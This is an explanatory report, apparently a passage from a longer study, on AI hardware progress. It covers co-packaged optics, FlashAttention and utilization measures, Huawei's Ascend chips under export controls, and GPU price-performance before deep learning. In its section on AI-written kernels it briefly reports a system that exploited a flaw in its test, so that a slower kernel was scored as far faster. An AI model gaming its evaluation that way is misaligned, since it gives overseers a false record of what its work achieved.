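Heat makes it harder to put optics beside a GPU than beside a switch chip. *Co-design of Silicon Microring Modulator beyond 200 Gb/s per Lane* (2026) explains that ring-shaped light modulators need built-in heaters and constant adjustment to stay at the right temperature. *VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter. Status and Perspectives* (2026) discusses using many slow lanes instead of a few fast ones. Slow lanes need simpler electronics, but each lane must be more reliable because there are more of them.

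### What has shipped

The co-packaged products in production by late 2026 are switches for the network between racks. Mujtaba reported in *NVIDIA’s First Co-Packaged Optics Switch Lands at Lambda, Cutting 3kW Per Rack* that the cloud company Lambda had received one of the first Quantum-X switches, which have 144 ports that each run at 800 gigabits per second. According to TrendForce, cited in Electronics360's *CPO switch production ramps up by Nvidia and Broadcom* (2026), Nvidia's Spectrum-X and Broadcom's Bailly were in mass production by July, though shortages of optical parts and advanced packaging could limit further growth.

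Pluggable modules are still the usual choice. According to *Co-Packaged Optics (CPO) Book* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2026), the modules have kept pace with what networks need, cost relatively little and work across suppliers.

Few independent measurements exist. The saving of 3 kilowatts per rack claimed in Mujtaba's headline concerns only power, not speed or reliability. If it refers to a 120-kilowatt GPU rack, the saving is 2.5%. At that rate, saving enough power for the 3,137 extra GPUs in the same headline would require a data centre with more than 120,000 GPUs. Nvidia has raised its claim about resilience from 10 to 15 times that of pluggable modules, but customers have not used the switches long enough to confirm either number.

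### Who would pay without AI

The P100, the first GPU with NVLink, also had scientific buyers, but scientists have less use for the 72-GPU rack. Nvidia's Rubin system for scientific simulation links only four GPUs. Without AI demand, supercomputer operators would probably keep buying small groups of linked chips and low-latency networks, though they replace their machines slowly. Large groups with a switch layer would lose most of their buyers.

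Optical links had other customers before the AI boom. *Findings of the 2nd Photonics and Electronics Technology for Extreme Scale Computing* (2021) attributed the market's growth to large cloud data centres, which needed links from tens of metres to 2 kilometres long. Supercomputers mostly used links shorter than 50 metres, with cheaper lasers. Inside the rack, optics had to compete with copper that cost only tens of cents per gigabit per second.

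Ordinary data centres were also moving towards co-packaged optics. *High Density Vertical Optical Interconnects for Passive Assembly* (2022) reported that the capacity of data-centre switch chips had doubled every two years and had reached 51.2 trillion bits per second in demonstrations. It proposed co-packaging as a way to continue this growth. At 21 picojoules per bit, pluggable links for such a switch use about 1.1 kilowatts, and their power use doubles with each doubling of capacity.

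AI demand doesn't seem to have shortened this two-year cycle. If the trend had continued from 2022, switches would have reached 102.4 trillion bits per second in 2024 and about 205 trillion in 2026. Nvidia planned its 102.4-trillion-bit Spectrum-X switch for the second half of 2026. The comparison is rough, because a demonstration can come years before a product. Without AI demand, cloud companies would probably have paid for faster switches on a similar schedule. They had less reason to hurry co-packaged optics because pluggable modules still worked, so they might have waited until around 2030 to adopt it.

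Telecom companies would have helped less because they buy optics mainly for long distances, where removing a few centimetres of electrical wiring saves little. They would still have paid for better lasers and fibre, some of which data centres could have used.

Optical links have more room to improve than matrix units. Lightmatter sends 16 colours of light through one fibre, for a total of 1.8 trillion bits per second, eight times as much as a single 224-gigabit lane. It claims its links use about 3 to 4 picojoules per bit, including the processor's circuits. But faster links shorten only the time chips spend communicating, so in the Llama example, even infinitely fast links would make Rubin at most 1.4 times as fast. Larger groups of chips could bring bigger gains by allowing other ways of dividing a model. Bernadskiy and colleagues calculate that their design would train a model with over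 a trillion weights 2.7 times as fast as copper links would, though this is a vendor's simulation.

If companies stopped only frontier training, they would still buy links within the rack, because inference also uses tensor and expert parallelism. Demand for the network between racks would fall more, because copies of a model have to exchange gradients across it during training but can answer requests independently during inference. Co-packaged optics has so far shipped only for the network between racks, so a halt to training could slow it more than it would slow in-rack links such as NVLink.

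If AI chip purchases collapsed, work on linking GPUs in groups of 576 and on placing optics beside the GPU would probably stop. Ordinary data centres could still use the finished switch designs and published standards, but optical suppliers would lose their largest source of growth, as they did after the telecom bust of 2001.

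## Software that gets more work from the same chips

Faster links reduce the time chips spend waiting for each other. Better software can do the same on chips operators already own, and it also cuts the time lost to memory and small operations. Epoch AI's figure of 49% growth a year excludes these gains because it uses peak rates.

### How engineers measure utilization

The usual measure is model FLOP utilization (MFU):

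MFU = tokens per second × operations per token ÷ (number of chips × peak operations per second per chip)

By the earlier rule, training takes about six operations per weight for each token. *Mecellem Models* (2026) describes a project that adapted existing language models to Turkish law. In one phase, 400 H100s trained a model with 1.7 billion weights on 7.35 million tokens per second:

1. The model needed 7.35 million × 6 × 1.7 billion = 7.5 × 10¹⁶ operations per second.
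2. The chips' 16-bit peak was 400 × 989 trillion = 4.0 × 10¹⁷ operations per second.
3. Dividing the first by the second gives an MFU of 19%.

The published median for this model is slightly higher, 20.3% to 20.7%, and leaves out time spent on saving checkpoints and on validation.

MFU counts only the operations the model requires, so a program can't raise its MFU by repeating calculations. It also differs from the "GPU utilization" monitoring tools display. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) points out that when a chip is waiting for memory, GPU utilization can stay high but MFU drops.

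The share of a chip's peak speed that software achieves depends on which peak is used. According to *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), Nvidia's training software reached 368 trillion operations per second per H100 when training DeepSeek-V3 in 8-bit numbers. That is 19% of the chip's 8-bit peak but 37% of its 16-bit peak. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) states that it uses the 16-bit peak even for 8-bit runs. It also reports the highest rate observed for each configuration and assigns tokens to experts at random, which avoids the uneven loads of a real model.

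Benchmarks also differ in how they count time. For TPUs, *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026) divides the work by the time the chip spends calculating, so idle periods don't lower the score.

### Where the time goes

In November 2026 the American company Reflection AI released Beam, an open model that uses 23.4 billion of its 501 billion weights for each token. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an MFU of 21% on B300 chips when training ran steadily, and 18% including the warm-up after restarts. Training on 23.8 trillion tokens takes about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which would take 2.0 million GPU-hours at 21% MFU and 2.3 million at 18%. The restarts therefore added roughly 300,000 GPU-hours.

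In a later phase, with texts of about 32,000 tokens, MFU fell to 13.7%. Part of that drop may come from the formula. Reflection AI counted six operations per active weight, which leaves out attention. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) adds a term for it:

operations per token = 6 × weights + 12 × layers × width × length of text

Here, width is how many numbers represent each token. For Llama 3.1 405B, attention adds 8% to the count at 8,192 tokens and 33% at 32,768. Leaving attention out of the count makes a chip look idle while it is doing necessary work.

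Most of the remaining loss happens inside each step. Chips wait for data from memory or from other chips, and they spend time on small operations that can't use the matrix units. *FlashAttention-2* (Dao, 2023) calculates that an operation outside the matrix units takes 16 times as long on an A100 as one inside them. If 5% of a program's operations ran outside the matrix units, and never at the same time as the rest, the matrix units would be busy 54% of the time.

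Several smaller losses can combine into a large one. Verhelst and colleagues treat utilization as the product of the share of cores in use, the share of cycles in which those cores aren't waiting, and the share of multipliers that are active. With illustrative values of 95%, 60% and 70%, utilization is only about 40%.

### Fused kernels and FlashAttention

A kernel is a program that carries out one operation on a GPU. In the standard version of attention, one kernel calculates the scores and writes them to HBM. A second kernel reads the scores, turns them into proportions and writes those to HBM. A third reads the proportions and uses them to combine the tokens' values. For a text of 8,192 tokens, each attention head has 67 million scores, which take up 134 megabytes as 16-bit numbers. That is far more than the 192 kilobytes of fast memory in each of an A100's processors.

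Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *FlashAttention*, fused these kernels into one that never writes the full table of scores to HBM:

1. The kernel loads a block of tokens into the fast memory on the chip and calculates their scores.
2. It raises a constant to the power of each score, measured relative to the highest score so far. This gives each value's weight.
3. It multiplies the values by their weights and adds them to a running total. It also keeps a running sum of the weights.
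4. When a later block contains a higher score, it scales down both running figures to match.
5. After the last block, it divides the total by the sum of the weights.

Suppose the first block has scores 1 and 2 with values 10 and 20, and the second block has score 3 with value 30. For simplicity, let each weight be 2 raised to the power of the score minus the highest score so far. The first block's weights are then 0.5 and 1, which add up to 1.5, and its weighted values add up to 25. The second block raises the highest score from 2 to 3, which halves these sums to 0.75 and 12.5. Adding the last value with a weight of 1 brings them to 1.75 and 42.5. Dividing 42.5 by 1.75 gives about 24.3, the same answer as processing both blocks at once.

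During training, the kernel recalculates the scores for the backward pass instead of storing them. In a test on an A100 with GPT-2, an early language model, this increased arithmetic by 13% but cut memory traffic from 40.3 gigabytes to 4.4. Running time fell from 41.7 milliseconds to 7.3.

Later versions changed the kernel to suit new chips or to use old ones better:

| Version | Chip | Main change | Share of 16-bit peak |
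|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention, 2022 | A100 | Keeps scores on the chip | 25–40% |
| FlashAttention-2, 2023 | A100 | Divides each text among more processors and does fewer slow operations | 50–73% |
| FlashAttention-3, 2024 | H100 | Multiplies matrices and calculates proportions at the same time | up to 75%, later 85% |
| FlashAttention-4, 2026 | B200 | Speeds up the exponentials and reduces traffic on the chip | up to 71% |

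Much of the software work for the H100 went into using its new hardware. The developers' post on *FlashAttention-3* reports that the previous version ran at about 350 trillion operations per second. Using the H100's new matrix and data-transfer instructions raised this to between 540 and 570 trillion, and overlapping the two kinds of calculation raised it to between 640 and 660 trillion. The 75% in the table is the best result in that post. *FlashAttention-3* (Shah et al., 2024) later reported up to 85%.

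Blackwell created a different problem, described in *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026). Its matrix units work twice as fast as the H100's, but its circuits for exponentials (the powers in step 2) are no faster. For a block of 128 by 128 scores, each B200 processor needs 1,024 clock cycles for the matrix arithmetic and 1,024 for the exponentials. By the same calculation, the H100 needs 2,048 and 1,024. If the matrix arithmetic and the exponentials didn't overlap, the B200 would need 2,048 cycles in total and the H100 3,072, so doubling the speed of the matrix units would make attention only 1.5 times as fast.

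FlashAttention-4 therefore calculates some exponentials with the chip's ordinary multiply-add circuits, using a polynomial approximation. It also skips the rescaling in step 4 when the maximum has hardly risen. In training, two processors share some of their inputs, which reduces traffic to the memory on the chip. Nvidia has since doubled the speed of the exponential circuits in the B300, so the best balance will change again.

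The same approach works beyond attention. *Mixture-of-Kittens* (2026) presents a single "megakernel" for the expert layers of models that run on Nvidia's 72-GPU racks.

### Compilers and communication libraries

Few developers write kernels by hand. XLA, Google's compiler for TPUs and other chips, takes a whole model as a list of operations and merges neighbouring ones so that intermediate results stay on the chip. It then chooses how to arrange the data and generates the machine code. Merging works well for simple operations such as adding two tables, but it is not enough to produce FlashAttention, which also depends on the algebra of rescaling. Dao and colleagues noted that merging is also limited in training, which still has to save many intermediate results for the backward pass.

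Triton, an open-source language and compiler, leaves more to the programmer. The programmer describes what happens to one block of data, and the compiler distributes the work among the circuits and manages the fast memory. This is easier than writing for the hardware directly, but the resulting code can be slower. Zadouri and colleagues found FlashAttention-4 up to 2.7 times as fast as a Triton version on the B200.

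That gap closed within months. In *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*, Stashuk, Yu and Shah (2026) used TLX, an extension of Triton, to write a kernel that was 7.3% faster than FlashAttention-4 on average over 24 tests. It was 1.5% slower in one common case, the forward pass of models that process each token without using later ones. The gain required both expert changes to the algorithm and a better compiler.

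Communication libraries such as Nvidia's NCCL move data between chips, and training software schedules those transfers. That software can split a batch in two and compute on one half while the chips exchange results for the other. In the earlier Llama example on Rubin, perfect overlap would cut the total time from 0.29 seconds to about 0.21, as much as infinitely fast links would. In practice the gain is smaller, because half-batches use the matrix units less efficiently and the transfers take up some of the chip's memory bandwidth.

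### Gains on unchanged chips

| Chip | Change in software | Period | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | FlashAttention to FlashAttention-2 | 2022–2023 | about 2 times |
| H100 | FlashAttention-2 to FlashAttention-3, both 16-bit | 2023–2024 | 1.6–2 times |
| B200 | FlashAttention-4 to the TLX kernel | March–September 2026 | 1.07 times |
| H100 | MLPerf round 3.1 to round 4.0 | September 2023–March 2024 | 2.5–3 times |

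The first three rows cover only attention, so the speedup for a whole model is smaller. The original FlashAttention trained BERT 15% faster than the MLPerf record on texts of 512 tokens. It trained GPT-2 three times as fast as ordinary research software did, on texts of about 1,000 tokens.

MLPerf is an industry benchmark that tests complete systems. In the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, Dally gave the figure in the table and attributed it to six months of tuning on the same hardware. He said Nvidia had only about a week to prepare for the earlier round because the H100 had just come out. The chip had actually been on sale since 2022, but the software may well have been new. A gain from such a rough start is weak evidence of how much a mature program could still improve, and Dally didn't separate the effect of better kernels from that of other changes.

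Dally also showed results from InferenceX, a public benchmark run by SemiAnalysis. It plots tokens per second per GPU against tokens per second per user. An operator can raise output per GPU just by serving more users at once, each more slowly, so a fair comparison has to hold the speed per user constant, as well as the chip, the model and the number format.

FlashAttention-3 shows why number format matters when measuring software gains. On the H100, better kernels raised the 16-bit rate from about 350 trillion operations per second to as much as 740 trillion, a factor of 2.1. Switching to 8-bit numbers raised it to nearly 1,200 trillion, another factor of 1.6. Comparing only the first and last figures would credit software with the full 3.4-fold gain, including the part that came from the change in format.

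Changes to the model can matter even more. Beam uses less than a twentieth of its weights for each token. A conventional model of the same size would need 21 times as much arithmetic, so even at an MFU of 72% it would take about six times as long per token as Beam does at 21%. The two models might not be equally capable, but the comparison shows that high utilization is a poor goal in itself. Beam also comes with a small second model that drafts several tokens for the main model to check together, which speeds up text generation without improving any kernel.

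### Kernels written by AI

Programs can search for faster kernels automatically, because speed is easy to measure. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose and test changes to code, had made a kernel used in training Gemini 23% faster. This cut Gemini's training time by 1%, which implies that the kernel had taken up only about 5% of that time.

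The tests can be unreliable. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced that its system had written kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as standard ones. Outside programmers soon found that the system had exploited a flaw in the company's test. One kernel listed as 150 times as fast as the standard version was actually about three times slower.

By 2026 researchers were working on kernels that are harder to improve. *AVO* (2026) uses AI agents to search for better attention kernels on Blackwell, and *CAKE* (2026) combines such agents with a compiler. According to *AVO*, FlashAttention-4 is already highly optimized, so further progress takes hardware expertise, broad exploration and repeated debugging. Large gains are unlikely. Dao puts the practical limit at 80% to 90% of peak, which is what well-tuned matrix multiplication reaches on the A100. If the B200 has a similar limit,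 a kernel already at 71% of peak can become at most 1.3 times as fast, whether a person or an AI writes it.

### How much room is left

Whole training runs have more room for improvement than single kernels. Dao trained GPT-style models on A100s at 72% model FLOPs utilization (MFU), while Beam reached 21% on much newer chips. Raising Beam's MFU to 85% would make training four times as fast. That is probably not achievable, because sparse models send tokens between experts on different chips and do little arithmetic with each weight they fetch.

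Software tuned for one chip can also lose efficiency on the next. FlashAttention-2 used up to 73% of the A100's peak but only about 35% of the H100's. The H100's peak was 3.2 times as high, but FlashAttention-2 ran only about 1.5 times as fast on it. Buyers got the rest of the speedup after engineers rewrote the kernel. Engineers had to rewrite it again for Blackwell, which can't run the H100's matrix instructions.

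### Who would keep paying

This work takes far less labor than designing a chip. Dao wrote the FlashAttention-2 paper alone, at Princeton and Stanford, and FlashAttention-4 has six authors, whereas Dally estimates that a new GPU takes 3,000 person-years. But AI companies now pay for much of the work. In their post on *FlashAttention-4*, the developers thank Together AI, Meta, xAI and Princeton for computing time, and several of them work at Meta, Nvidia or Together AI. Nvidia has since built many of FlashAttention-4's techniques into its cuDNN library, which now performs about as well as FlashAttention-4.

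If companies stopped only frontier training, operators would have as much reason as before to speed up inference on the chips they own. If AI chip purchases collapsed, owners would keep their chips longer, which would make better software more valuable, but Nvidia and the AI companies would have less money to pay engineers. Universities could continue some of the work, since FlashAttention-4 is open source and the installed chips would still be there to test on.

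If fewer new chips came out, engineers could spend less time rewriting kernels and more time improving them. Utilization might then rise for a few years, but the gains would run out. Even the unlikely fourfold improvement for Beam would equal only about three and a half years of growth at 49% a year.

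## Huawei's Ascend chips and lagging process nodes

Software can get more out of an old chip, but the Chinese company Huawei can't buy newer transistors and needs other gains as well. Its Ascend accelerators are therefore a test of how far design can replace a better manufacturing process.

### What export controls deny Huawei

US export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, out of China. Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, therefore has to use older machines and expose a wafer several times to print one fine layer, which is slower and more expensive. Epoch AI puts SMIC's best process in mass production, N+3, at 113 million transistors per square millimetre. The TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin fits 224 million in the same area. In December 2024, the US also tightened controls on HBM exports to China. In *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*,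 Huawei's Eric Xu (2025) told customers that mainland China would lag in process nodes for "a relatively long time".

Huawei's older chips are only a partial test, because they contain foreign parts. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) reports that every Ascend 910B and 910C that the US government and outside laboratories examined had dies from TSMC's 7 nm process. Huawei got around the sanctions by buying about $500 million of wafers through another company, Sophgo. The newer 950 series depends much more on SMIC.

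### From the 910B to the 970

The table gives peak rates in trillions of operations per second. Those for the 910B and 910C come from dividing system totals and published efficiency figures:

| Chip | Processor dies | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 910B | 1 | about 390 | about 750 | none | 64 GB | 1.6 TB/s |
| 910C | 2 | 780 | 1,500 | none | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s |
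| 950PR | 2 | – | 1,000 | 2,000 | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s |
| 950DT | 2 | – | 1,000 | 2,000 | 144 GB | 4 TB/s |
| 960 (2027) | – | – | 2,000 | 4,000 | 288 GB | 9.6 TB/s |
| 970 (2028) | – | – | 4,000 | 8,000 | 288 GB | 14.4 TB/s |

The 910C can be compared with Nvidia's A100 at a fixed process, since TSMC also made the A100 at 7 nm. The 910C is 2.5 times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic. Its two dies cover about 1,330 square millimetres, 1.6 times the area of the A100's single die (826), so it does about 1.5 times as much arithmetic per square millimetre. Smaller transistors can't explain that difference. Higher power might explain some of it, and the A100 also uses some of its area for 64-bit circuits for scientific computing.

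The 950 is slower than the 910C in 8-bit arithmetic. Huawei reduced each die from about 665 to 400 square millimetres, probably to improve yield. Epoch AI assumes, for illustration, that 70% of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre phone processors work. At the same defect density, the Poisson model gives a yield of 18% for the 910C's die size and 35% for the 950's, so a wafer of the smaller dies would contain about twice as much working silicon. Actual yields may be higher, because Huawei can switch off faulty cores.

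The 950's main gain in arithmetic is its 4-bit mode, and Huawei's forecasts reflect this. Xu said a system of 8,192 950DTs would train models 17 times as fast as the earlier system of 384 910Cs and run them 26.5 times as fast. The new system has 21 times as many chips, so each chip would be about 20% slower at training but about 24% faster at inference, which can use 4-bit numbers.

Huawei plans for its Ascend 970, due in 2028, to have four times the throughput of the Ascend 950. Epoch AI expects the 970's process to fit 20% more transistors in the same area, so the remaining factor of 3.3 would have to come from larger dies, more dies per package and better circuits.

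### What has shipped, and whose memory it uses

The 950PR went into mass production in early 2026. Huawei said in September that customers had deployed more than 1,000 systems built from the 910C and that the 950 systems were in large-scale commercial use (City News Service, *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up*, 2026). By late November, Huawei was selling both versions of the 950 in South Korea (*Huawei начала продавать ИИ-ускорители в Южной Корее*, 2026). On 30 November, it opened its 950 cloud service to overseas customers (TechNode, *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets*, 2026).

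It is less clear whether anyone runs the 8,192-chip Atlas 950 at full size. A 950DT cluster that opened in Shantou in November cost 1 billion yuan, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). At Huawei's indicated price of more than 250,000 yuan per card, that budget would buy fewer than 4,000 cards, even with nothing spent on buildings or networks.

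Huawei has not yet launched the Ascend 960 or 970. It has moved up the launch of the 960DT by three quarters, to early 2027. It also announced a system of 4,096 Ascend 960 chips (dpa-AFX's *Huawei Moves Up Ascend 960DT AI Chip Launch To Q1 2027* (2026)), far fewer than the 15,488 in the system Xu described a year earlier.

Memory limits production more than processor dies do. The 910C uses HBM from Samsung and SK hynix, and Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei stockpiled 13 million stacks before the export controls, enough for 1.6 million chips at eight stacks each. Samsung told Wccftech that it strictly complies with US export rules.

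Huawei describes the memory in both 950 chips as its own HBM. Epoch AI thinks the 950PR's memory is more like the low-power memory in phones, because a purported photograph shows it too far from the processor to be HBM. That memory is easier to get in China but slower, so Huawei sells the 950PR for the first stage of inference, when the chip processes the user's whole prompt at once and does more arithmetic per byte fetched from memory.

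The 950DT needs real HBM, and Huawei doesn't say who makes it. No Chinese company yet produces HBM in volume, according to *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026). The leading candidate, CXMT, planned to begin limited production of HBM3E in late 2026 with a yield of 20% to 30%, compared with about 70% at SK hynix (The Standard, *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*). Epoch AI estimates that Chinese HBM will be enough for 240,000 950DTs in 2026, and smuggled HBM for another 80,000. Huawei has told some customers to find their own HBM, according to a report in The Information cited in *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026).

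### CloudMatrix 384

Huawei makes up for slow chips by linking more of them. Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, describe a system of 384 Ascend 910Cs in 16 racks, four of which hold only switches:

1. Eight accelerators and four general-purpose processors share a node with seven switch chips.
2. Each of these switch chips has 16 outgoing links, one to each of 16 second-level switches.
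3. Each second-level switch has 48 ports, one for each of the system's 48 nodes.

Data sent between any two nodes therefore passes through only three switches. Zuo and colleagues, most of whom work for Huawei, report that bandwidth is less than 3% lower between nodes than within a node, and that the added delay is less than a microsecond.

Copper cables can't reach across 16 racks, so the system needs 6,912 optical modules, or 18 per accelerator. Nvidia announced a similar system of 256 H100s in 2022 but never put it into production. Patel and colleagues say the Nvidia system's optical modules and two levels of switches made it too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable.

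The comparison with Nvidia's rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs, the GB200 NVL72, uses Patel and colleagues' estimates and per-chip figures from GIXtools' *Huawei showcases CloudMatrix 384 AI system to rival Nvidia’s flagship*:

| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations, trillion/s | 384 × 780 = 300,000 | 72 × 2,500 = 180,000 | 1.7 |
| Memory capacity | 384 × 128 GB = 49 TB | 72 × 192 GB = 14 TB | 3.6 |
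| Memory bandwidth | 384 × 3.2 = 1,230 TB/s | 72 × 8 = 576 TB/s | 2.1 |
| Power | about 490 kW | 120 kW | 4.1 |
| 16-bit operations per watt, trillion/s | 300,000 ÷ 490,000 = 0.61 | 180,000 ÷ 120,000 = 1.5 | 0.41 |

Huawei's system uses about 2.5 times as much energy per operation. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* gives a factor of 2.3. The optical modules account for little of the gap. The earlier estimate for modules without a signal processor was 13 picojoules per bit. At that rate, 6,912 modules carrying 400 gigabits per second each would use about 36 kilowatts, or 7% of the total. Most of the rest of the gap must come from the chips and the equipment around them.

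Huawei's lead in throughput also depends on the number format. The 910C has no 4-bit mode, so Huawei's 16-rack system peaks at about 580 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second. Nvidia's single rack can perform about 720 quadrillion dense 4-bit operations per second. For a model that works well in 4 bits, the Nvidia rack is therefore about 25% faster than Huawei's 16 racks.

The Atlas 950 takes this approach further. Xu claimed it would have 6.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's Rubin rack, but it needs 114 times as many chips, so each 950DT would be about 6% as fast as a Rubin. It also gives up the CloudMatrix's equal connections between chips. Epoch AI describes racks of 64 chips, groups of 16 racks, and another layer of switches connecting eight such groups, so traffic between distant chips shares links that may be congested. Huawei hasn't published figures showing how much bandwidth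 distant chips get.

### Huawei's tests and its customers' experience

Zuo and colleagues tested the CloudMatrix with DeepSeek-R1. Each 910C generated 1,943 tokens per second and processed 6,688 prompt tokens per second. They compare this with DeepSeek's own service, where each H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, averaged 1,850 generated tokens and 4,026 prompt tokens per second. The H800 figures come from a live service with uneven traffic, while Huawei controlled the length of the prompts in its test.

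Zuo and colleagues also divide the output by each chip's peak rate. The 910C produces 1.29 tokens per second for every trillion operations per second of peak compute, and the H800 produces 0.93. Most of that 38% advantage comes from the 910C's lower peak, since its output is only 5% higher. Memory usually limits text generation, so a chip with fewer multipliers scores better on this measure without being faster. The results show that Huawei's software can use the hardware well for inference. But a Huawei scientist said the company published the paper to build confidence in Chinese chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's brute force AI tactic seems to be working*.

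Ascend chips have done less well in training. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on them and couldn't complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, so it went back to Nvidia. Leading Chinese developers still train mainly on Nvidia chips and use Chinese ones mostly for inference, according to Inc. Russia. Huawei now claims that its Atlas 950 cloud service can sustain 40 days of stable training (City News Service's *Huawei's Latest AI Cluster Service Open For Global Consumers*), but a large model trained on it by an outside customer would be better evidence.

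DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs, half of Epoch AI's estimate for the chip's 2026 production. DeepSeek knows the chips' faults and evidently still finds them worth buying, although export controls leave it few alternatives.

### What design could not replace

Linking more chips gave Huawei competitive throughput and memory per system, but it didn't make each operation cheaper. Epoch AI assumed a price of $20,000 for the 950DT. In September, Huawei's indicated price rose above $37,000 because of the memory shortage, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). The price of the 950PR below dates from January and comes from a newsletter, AsiaAI.FYI's *China's AI Chip Price Surge* (2026):

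| Chip | Price | 4-bit operations per $1,000, trillion/s | Memory bandwidth per $1,000, GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | about $12,000 | 168 | 134 |
| 950DT, assumed price | $20,000 | 100 | 200 |
| 950DT, September 2026 | $37,255 | 54 | 107 |
| Nvidia B300 | about $40,000 | 338 | 200 |

At the assumed price, the 950DT matched the B300 in memory bandwidth per dollar. At the September price, it offers about half as much bandwidth per dollar as the B300 and a sixth as much 4-bit arithmetic. These prices come from a protected market with a shortage, so they are weak evidence of what the chips cost to make.

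Huawei trails Nvidia most in production volume. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips would equal 880,000 H100s in computing power and Nvidia's 23 million, which puts Huawei's total at less than 4% of Nvidia's. Linking chips together can't close this gap, because larger systems use more of the same limited supply.

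Older transistors explain only part of the performance gap per chip. Rubin's dense 4-bit rate is 17.5 times that of the Ascend 950. Transistor density accounts for a factor of 2. If each of Rubin's two main dies is close to the maximum size, their larger area accounts for another factor of 2.1. That leaves a factor of about 4 for power, clock speed and circuit design. The older process also contributes to these last two factors, because Huawei chose small dies due to poor yields, and less efficient transistors allow fewer operations within the same power limit.

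### Why the case says little about AI demand

Huawei lost access to better manufacturing while demand for its chips was growing. It can't make enough Ascend 950s, Chinese AI companies need an alternative to Nvidia, and the government backs its chip development. Its experience therefore shows what a well-funded designer can do without new transistors. A company whose AI customers had left could still have chips made on TSMC's best process, but it might not be able to pay for a new design.

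Some of Huawei's methods have roots outside AI. Xu credits three decades of work on telecom networks for the optical links in its systems. Huawei is also using its phones to develop LogicFolding, which splits a processor's circuits between two stacked dies. Epoch AI reports that Huawei's 2026 phone processor is the first to use it and, by Huawei's figures, fits 54% more transistors into each square millimetre of the chip's footprint. Phone dies are small and cool, and Huawei sells tens of millions of phones, so it can improve the process on phones before the first Ascend chip uses it in 2030. Phone sales will have funded four years of that development, but stacking two large, hot accelerator dies will still need AI customers.

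## Graphics chips before deep learning as a baseline

Huawei had plenty of AI customers but no access to the newest transistors. Ten years earlier, Nvidia and AMD could use each new manufacturing process as it arrived, but most of their customers were gamers and scientists. How fast price-performance improved in those years gives a rough idea of how fast it might improve without AI buyers.

### What Epoch AI measured

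In 2022 Epoch AI analysed the prices and peak 32-bit rates of 470 GPUs that Nvidia, AMD and Intel released between 2006 and 2021. It merged a dataset of 223 GPUs from the Median Group, a research organisation, with one of 413 from *Summarizing CPU and GPU Design Trends with Product Data* (Sun, Agostini and colleagues, 2019). It removed duplicates and left out GPUs from before 2006, because they couldn't run general programs and most of their data sheets listed no operation rate.

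The researchers plotted the logarithm of operations per second per dollar against each card's release date and fitted a straight line. The slope gives a doubling time, which converts to a yearly rate:

growth per year = 2^(1 ÷ doubling time in years) − 1

For all 470 cards the doubling time was 2.46 years, so price-performance grew by 2^(1 ÷ 2.46) − 1, or 33% a year. The table gives 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

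| Group | Cards | Doubling time, years | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All GPUs | 470 | 2.46 (2.24–2.72) | 33% (29–36%) |
| GPUs used in machine learning | 26 | 2.07 (1.54–3.13) | 40% (25–57%) |
| Best value in each month | 57 | 2.95 (2.54–3.52) | 26% (22–31%) |
| All GPUs with a 16-bit rate | 91 | 2.30 (1.69–3.62) | 35% (21–51%) |

The cards used in machine learning seem to have improved faster, but the interval for their estimated rate is wide and includes the rate for all GPUs. Epoch AI also suspects that AI laboratories bought better cards as their budgets grew, which would make the measured trend steeper even if the technology progressed at the same pace.

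### Slower and faster estimates

Asya Bergal had found much slower progress in AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020), partly because she followed the cheapest card per unit of performance at each date instead of fitting a line through every card. Epoch AI's own best-value group also improved more slowly than the average card.

The cost of 32-bit performance fell 17% a year based on release prices, so a dollar bought about 20% more each year (1 ÷ 0.83). Bergal trusted the asking prices of shops and resellers more. She had 38,138 of these, for 352 GPUs, and discarded the cheapest 5% as probable one-off bargains. By that measure, a tenfold gain in performance per dollar took 17 years, or about 14.5% a year. Epoch AI cites her 32-bit result as a tenfold gain in 14.7 years, about halfway between her two estimates.

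Other estimates are higher. The Median Group estimated a doubling time of 1.5 years, or 59% growth a year, but corrected its work after Epoch AI found problems in it. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* cites Baily and colleagues, who found that the price of 32-bit performance fell about 24% a year across laptop, desktop and data-centre GPUs. That equals 32% growth in price-performance, almost the same as Epoch AI's main result.

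### Where the period before AI ends

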